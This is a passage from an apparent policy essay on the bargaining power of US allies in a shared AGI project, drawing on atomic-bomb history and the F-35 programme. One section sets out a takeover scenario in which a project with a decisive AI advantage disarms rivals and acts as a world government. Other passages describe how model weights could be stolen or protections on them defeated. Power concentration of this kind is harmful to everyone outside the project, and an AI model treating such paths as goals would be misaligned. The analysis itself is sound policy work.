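The cut-offs worked against the United States' aim of getting other countries to build on American AI. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the ban undermined the government's own export programme and made other countries want independent AI more. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that some foreign governments began to doubt they could depend on American models. Froman thinks that others may choose independence even if their own models are worse.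 This risk probably gives allies some informal protection, since the government withdrew both restrictions within three weeks of them becoming public. But it might have withdrawn them just because it had finished its security checks.

### Allies' access to restricted chips

The United States has a longer record of treating allies unequally on chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries by risk for chip exports, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The rule let eighteen allies and partners buy chips almost freely, but it put Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, in a second group with caps on chip imports. The Trump administration cancelled the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it.

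Gulf countries then negotiated their own terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The allies in Pax Silica still have no such fixed quantity, but the United States only permitted the Gulf companies to buy chips and made no promise about later generations.

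A year later the department tightened its rules again. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), it now requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass the chips on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, the same day that Singapore joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration.

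Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, but membership did not exempt it from the licence requirement. The United States can still grant licences, and it has good reason to worry about smuggling to China.

### Ways to make a share harder to revoke

An ally could rely less on American goodwill if it controlled something physical or held part of a key. These methods exist in some form, but no government is known to have used them to secure a share of a frontier model.

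| Method | Status in December 2026 | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres on allied soil | In use, often run by American companies | More sites to guard, and a host could seize the chips |
| Weights in several countries | In use for open models and some sealed commercial ones | Each copy is another chance of theft |
| Split encryption keys | In use for other secrets, proposed for AGI weights | Partners could block urgent work |
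| Escrow | In use for ordinary software, only an idea for AGI weights | One more copy to protect |
| Access tied to continued supply | Possible by contract, untried for a joint AGI project | A dispute could slow safety work |

An ally could host data centres on its soil, which would give it physical control over the chips. But if an American company runs the site, it may be able to delete the weights remotely or stop sending new weights. American law also applies to the site. Under the November rule, operators of data centres abroad must investigate who owns and controls their customers, so a host cannot lend its computing time to whomever it likes.

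**Weights in several countries.** Anyone can download an open model, and its maker cannot recall it, but American companies do not release their strongest models this way. In 2025 Google began offering Gemini models that run in customers' own data centres, and Singaporean government agencies were among the early users. The customer can run the model but cannot read or copy its weights. An ally with such a system would be safer from a sudden cut-off, although it would still need Google for updates.

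The risk that someone steals the weights grows with each site that holds them. If each data centre has a 2% chance of a theft in a given year (an invented figure), nine independent sites have about a 17% chance of at least one. The partners cannot undo a theft, because the thief can make more copies.

Forethought's plan would protect the model weights with **split encryption keys**, using mathematics that dates from 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each government holds one point on the line. Any two governments can draw the line and find the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about it. A more complicated curve can require any six governments out of nine. The organisation that manages the internet's address system splits the backup of its master key in a similar way among seven people in different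 countries, any five of whom can restore it.

A split key does not protect the weights while the model is running. Nvidia's recent data centre chips can keep weights encrypted until they are inside the processor, which would make it harder for the operator to copy them. But in October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat related protections with about $1,000 of equipment, and a government that controls the building has that access.

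A split key also gives an ally only a veto. Japan and enough other partners could refuse to unlock a new model until they received their computing time, but they could not use the key to make the United States run the model for them. Four of nine partners could also delay an urgent safety fix that needed the key.

**Escrow.** Companies that depend on another firm's software sometimes pay a third party to hold a copy of its source code and release it if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AGI agreement could put model weights in escrow too and release them to Japan if, for instance, the United States cut off Japan's access for more than 30 days without a security reason that both sides accepted. The partners would need to deposit each new model, or the copy would soon be of little use.

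Whether this worked would depend on where the copy was kept. If the holder was in the United States, the government could forbid the release with an export order like the one it sent to Anthropic. A holder in Switzerland would be harder to stop, but the United States would have to approve the export before any dispute began. A copy in storage is easier to protect than one in use because the holder can keep it off every network.

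**Access tied to continued supply.** An ally could make its next delivery depend on how much computing time it had received so far. In the example above, Japan's 102,400 chips should provide about 224 million chip-hours every three months. If the project delivered only 90% of that, Japan could hold back 10% of the chipmaking materials due in the next three months. A small, automatic response would be more believable than a threat to stop all deliveries, and less likely to provoke a trade war.

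The United States already bargains this way. In October 2025 it reportedly approved the first Nvidia chip sales under its agreement with the Emirates only after the Emirates had planned matching investments in America. An ally would find this harder, because its companies own the materials. The method would work best for an input the United States could not stockpile, such as photoresist.

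## Why a decisive advantage would strain the bargain

An ally that can withhold photoresist has leverage only while the project needs it. The other protections in an AGI agreement also depend on the United States having something to lose by breaking it. AGI could reduce that loss and greatly increase what the United States would gain by breaking the agreement. The danger is greatest if the project gains a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no other country or group of countries could resist what the leader wanted.

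### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose the United States has promised an ally a fraction *s* of the project's value, *V*. The United States gives up *sV* if it keeps the promise and loses *F* + *P* if it breaks it, where *F* is the value of the cooperation the ally would withdraw and *P* is the harm from other penalties, such as trade retaliation and the distrust of other allies. If the United States were purely self-interested, it would keep the promise only if *sV* were less than *F* + *P*.

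The table applies this to an ally with a 10% share, using invented annual figures.

| Project's value | Ally's 10% | Cost of breaking the promise | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion | Yes |
| $10 trillion | $1 trillion | $30 billion | No |
| $100 billion, after AI replaces most allied inputs | $10 billion | $8 billion | No |

With $30 billion at stake, the promise fails once the project is worth more than $300 billion a year. In the last row, the project is no more valuable than in the first, but AI can now do the work of allied engineers and suppliers, so the United States would lose little if they stopped contributing.

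If the project were worth $10 trillion, the United States could keep the ally's cooperation by offering it less than $30 billion, rather than cutting it off completely. The ally's share would fall from 10% to less than 0.3%, yet it might receive more money than it did when the project was small. A government that mainly wanted income might accept this, but one that joined to avoid American domination would have lost that protection.

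The formula leaves out some reasons for keeping promises. Officials may honour an agreement because they think it is right, and voters may expect them to. The United States can also give up much less than *sV* by sharing. If the project discovers a cancer drug, for example, the United States loses very little by telling Japan how to make it. The formula fits best where one country's gain is another's loss, as with scarce computing time, military power and control of the project.

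### Sunk investments and shifting power

The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar problem in 1971. A mining company can get good terms from a foreign government before it builds a mine, because the government wants the investment. Once the mine is running, the company cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes. Economists call this an obsolescing bargain. An ally that has paid for data centres in Texas is in the same position as the company, because it cannot move them if the United States changes the terms.

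In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon considers two states that both know one of them will soon be stronger. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, since that might prevent a war now. But nobody can enforce the promise, and the rising state will want better terms once it is stronger. Before the First World War, for example, Russia could in theory have promised Austria-Hungary that it would show restraint in the Balkans after the Russian army had grown. Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing".

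On this account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. American allies could have the same fear about AGI without expecting the United States to use force against them.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and preventive wars. Agreements break down when power shifts by a large amount in a short time. In one version, a war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are dividing. If the declining side cares enough about the future and expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points, it prefers to fight now and lock in its current prospects.

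Allies would not go to war with the United States over computing time, but they could hold back chip supplies, refuse to join, or start a rival project while those choices still mattered. War is a more realistic danger with adversaries. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state close to building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and finds a significant risk that others would attack it first.

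Fearon also describes a remedy, in which the rising state hands over some of the sources of its new strength. European powers used to do this with territory, allowing their rivals compensating gains. In an AGI project, the equivalent would be for the United States to hand chips or model weights to its allies before it gains the advantage.

Another line of research suggests the problem may be less common than Fearon's model implies. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises work by Debs and Monteiro, who argue that if everyone can see a military build-up, the threat of a response will deter it. On their account, war requires uncertainty about what the rising state is doing. Allies can see a data centre under construction, but they need staff inside the laboratory to see a better training method. Those staff might therefore do more to protect the bargain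 than their number would suggest.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

The United States has already shared a project of this importance with an ally. In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in atomic bomb research, and in October President Franklin Roosevelt suggested a joint effort. Prime Minister Winston Churchill did not reply until December, and the programmes stayed separate. By July 1942 the Americans were catching up so fast that Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, called Britain's early work "a dwindling asset".

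He was right. By the end of the year, American officials had decided that they no longer needed much British help, and they stopped sharing most of their results. Britain retaliated by keeping its scientists at home, which slowed some American work. But British officials estimated that building a bomb without the Americans would take about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel during the war, so they decided to seek American cooperation again.

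Churchill and Roosevelt signed an agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. Its text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), gave Britain a decision right over the bomb, because neither country would use it against anyone else without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work and allocate scarce materials. Scientists in the same field would exchange information fully, but the committee would decide case by case what to share about large plants.

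Britain's postwar rights were much weaker. Churchill agreed to let the American president set the terms for any industrial or commercial benefits, and disclaimed any interest in them beyond what the president considered fair. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders initialled a broader promise that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it.

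Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find an authenticated copy of the Hyde Park memorandum. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of the memorandum, which an officer had flown out from London.

The decision right worked while the war lasted. Britain consented to the bombing of Japan on 4 July 1945. In November, President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation", but they soon disagreed about what it covered.

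Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* gives the State Department's account of the dispute. Britain wanted help with reactors that would make plutonium. Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime work and was entitled to the results of the joint project. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, and that he would not have signed it on any other understanding.

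Congress then made most of the argument irrelevant by passing the McMahon Act in August 1946, which barred exchanges about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. The Act also made passing on secret atomic data to help a foreign country a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), the only international agreements protected were treaties approved by the Senate and agreements that Congress approved later. The Quebec and Hyde Park documents were neither. A later Congress could override an executive agreement on AGI in the same way.

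Britain still had uranium. A July 1946 arrangement split new ore equally, so stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short, and Washington reopened negotiations. Under a January 1948 arrangement, the United States got most of the available ore, and Britain got exchanges of information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, which ended Britain's right to consent to the bomb's use. Arneson acknowledges that the United States shared less than Britain wanted even in those nine areas.

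Britain had meanwhile restarted its own programme. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Congress changed the law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed a new agreement the next day. The U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* allows the United States to exchange weapon data with a nation that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" on its own. Britain therefore regained access once it could develop nuclear weapons without American help.

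This partnership has lasted. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* describes continuing exchanges on warheads, naval reactors and nuclear threats, and the governments extended the agreement indefinitely in November 2024.

The history fits the formula fairly well. Britain delivered its main contribution, its scientists' work, before 1946, and the value of what it wanted in return had risen enormously. But the American government had other reasons for the break. A British physicist was arrested for spying in February 1946, while Congress was debating the law. American negotiators also worried that a new secret agreement would undermine talks on international control at the United Nations, and that plutonium plants in Britain would be exposed in another war. The promises were worded vaguely enough for Truman to deny breaking them.

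If Congress ever applied the test in the 1958 clause to AI, an ally that had closed its own AI programme to join an American one would fail it.

### Turkey and the F-35

The F-35 fighter programme, Belfield's preferred model for an AGI partnership, gives partners a more commercial bargain. Eight countries shared the cost of developing it with the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2018). Britain, the only top-tier partner, paid about $2 billion, and Turkey, one of the smallest contributors, paid $175 million. In return, partners got earlier deliveries, staff places in the programme office, some influence over the design and the chance to bid for work, but no guarantee that any company would win a contract.

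Turkey benefited from this for a time. Its companies made more than 900 parts. SpaceWar reports that they had $1 billion of work commitments and could have expected $9 billion in orders over the programme's life.

Then Turkey bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that its radars would collect information on how to detect the F-35. In June 2019 the Pentagon said it would stop training Turkish personnel on the aircraft by 31 July unless Turkey cancelled the purchase. Ellen Lord, the official in charge of procurement, said that all of the steps were reversible, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The first S-400 equipment reached an air base near Ankara on 12 July, and five days later the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 programme. Lord said that Turkey could not operate "a Russian intelligence collection platform"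 near places that housed and repaired the F-35, according to Janes.

Turkey objected to what it called a unilateral step. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Press Release Regarding the U.S.'s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) that the claimed risk to the aircraft was baseless, and complained that nobody had answered its proposal for a working group that would include NATO. Lord said the other partners were "aligned" with the American decision. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2019) includes updates to the programme's plans to carry out the removal. By December 2024, 19 governments had agreed to buy the aircraft but only seven were cost-sharing partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024).

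Supplying 900 parts did little to protect Turkey's place in the F-35 program. Israel Hayom's *US boots Turkey off F-35 program over Russian missile deal* (2019) reports that Lord put the engineering cost of moving the work at $500–600 million. That was less than $250,000 for each of the 2,456 aircraft the Pentagon planned to buy. A supplier of hundreds of parts may look essential but still be fairly cheap to remove if those parts are replaceable.

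Turkey's removal from the F-35 program shows how a partner can lose its place in an American-led military project. Washington decided that Turkey was a security risk, the other partners went along, and no outside body reviewed the decision. An AGI project would probably involve even more sensitive technology, and an ally's purchase of Chinese chips could cause a similar dispute. The case is only weak evidence that a lead state will break its promises when it becomes stronger, because the United States did not have a decisive advantage over Turkey, gave it a warning and a way to stay, and did not remove it to avoid sharing the aircraft.

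### The first AGI project as a world government

In the atomic case, Britain could regain its place by building its own bomb. A large enough lead in AI might prevent an ally from doing the same. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) sets out the argument behind Forethought's warning that the first AGI project could become a world government.

The argument starts with the project's board, which by default would decide what the AI should value and whom it should obey. The board would then control the AI's behaviour and that of any systems the AI helped to build. If AGI quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop them from developing rival systems. The project alone would decide whether to give power back.

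MacAskill and Hadshar call the prospect of a decisive advantage speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement continues and how little the project needs from outsiders. Other countries might also restrain the project by threatening war, or by withholding parts for chipmaking until they received the model weights. Those threats would be less likely to work against a project that already included the chipmaking allies. The Netherlands could gain a vote by joining, but its membership could also weaken one of the few outside restraints on the project.

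They still prefer a project run by several democracies to one run by a single government, because it would be harder for one leader to take over. For example, if a takeover required four leaders to collude, and each country had a 20% chance of a leader with authoritarian aims, the chance that all four had such aims would be 0.16%, assuming the risks are independent. In a comment on the note, Ebenezer Dukakis points to the danger of failures that happen together. The same political movement could well win power in several allied countries at once.

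MacAskill and Hadshar recommend fixed votes that give larger countries more weight. If votes followed population, a country could gain power after AGI by creating digital citizens or raising children with robots. If every country had an equal vote, small countries would have far more influence per person than the United States, which would probably refuse to join on those terms. But fixed votes could also become unfair, because if Canada's population grew tenfold and Japan's did not, each country would still have the same number of votes as before.

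A formal agreement on shares does not guarantee that the leader will respect them. If the United States controlled the AI, the army and the data centres, an ally with 5% of the votes could do little if the United States ignored the result. In the formula, *V* would be almost everything and *F* + *P* almost nothing. The vote would have to constrain the project before then, for instance by deciding whose instructions the AI accepts. An ally might sensibly give up some computing time for a veto over that decision.

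MacAskill and Hadshar also want members to renegotiate after a set number of years, as Intelsat's did, when AI can help them design a better arrangement. If the American lead has grown by then, the allies could protect themselves somewhat by keeping the old shares in force until every founder accepts new ones. The United States would then have to break the agreement to change the shares without their consent.

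### Whether the advantage would be sudden

AGI may arrive gradually, as systems improve over years, with no single moment when the balance of power changes. Powell's results suggest this would make a breakdown less likely. In the earlier example, a single 50-point shift would be enough to cause a fight, but ten successive five-point shifts would not.

This is only partly reassuring for allies. Powell describes a related model by Fearon in which power shifts smoothly and the two sides never fight. The rising state keeps demanding more, and the other side prefers to concede each time. An AGI agreement could likewise remain formally in force while the ally accepted a smaller share at every renewal.

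Competition could also prevent a decisive advantage. In 2026 more than one company was at the frontier. But the leading companies are all American, and a US-led project might combine them. Public comparisons may also understate the leaders' advantage over everyone else, since a company can hold back its best model, as Anthropic did with an early version of Mythos.

Even a rival that stays six months behind might not restrain the leader. If the capability of the best AI doubles every six months, on some suitable measure, the leader has twice the rival's capability. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same six-month delay gives the leader 64 times the rival's capability.

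### Whether the leader would still need allies

AGI would not immediately replace ASML's machines or Korean memory factories. New factories take years to build, as TSMC found in Arizona, and robots would also take time to build. AGI could even make allied supplies more valuable, because each extra chip would do more useful work.

This matters to the formula because it has so far treated *F* as fixed or falling. Suppose instead that losing allied supplies would always cost the project 15% of its value. A 10% share would then be worth honouring whether the project earned $100 billion or $10 trillion. The ally's share is safe only while it is smaller than the loss the project would suffer if the ally left.

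The United States may also want military bases, trade and political support from its allies. These count towards *F* only if the ally would really withdraw them. Britain let American bombers use its airfields from 1948, while the McMahon Act still restricted the sharing of American nuclear information, because it needed protection from the Soviet Union. Turkey stayed in NATO after the United States removed it from the F-35 programme. In both cases the United States broke off cooperation on a sensitive technology and kept most of the wider alliance.

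### Paying in instalments

An ally that ties each delivery to the computing time it has already received also limits its losses. If it promised $50 billion of equipment and delivered $5 billion each quarter, it would lose about $5 billion if the project withheld the computing time it owed, compared with $50 billion if the ally had delivered everything upfront. Economists have similarly modelled foreign investment under weak contracts, with companies investing too little at first and more as the relationship continues.

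This method is weakest at the last instalment, because an ally that has delivered everything has nothing left to withhold, and the United States can see that moment coming. An agreement with no fixed end date avoids a known final instalment, but AGI could create one by making further deliveries unnecessary. Instalments therefore protect benefits that arrive during construction much better than they protect a promised share of the world after AGI. Canada received one such benefit during construction, a seat on Artemis II, before it finished its arm for Gateway.

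The United States, for its part, would object to an ally holding back its contribution until it saw results, because the project would need most of the money and equipment early, to build the data centres and train the model. As a compromise, the ally could receive chips on its own soil as it paid, but the United States would then have to give up some control before it knew how large its advantage would be.
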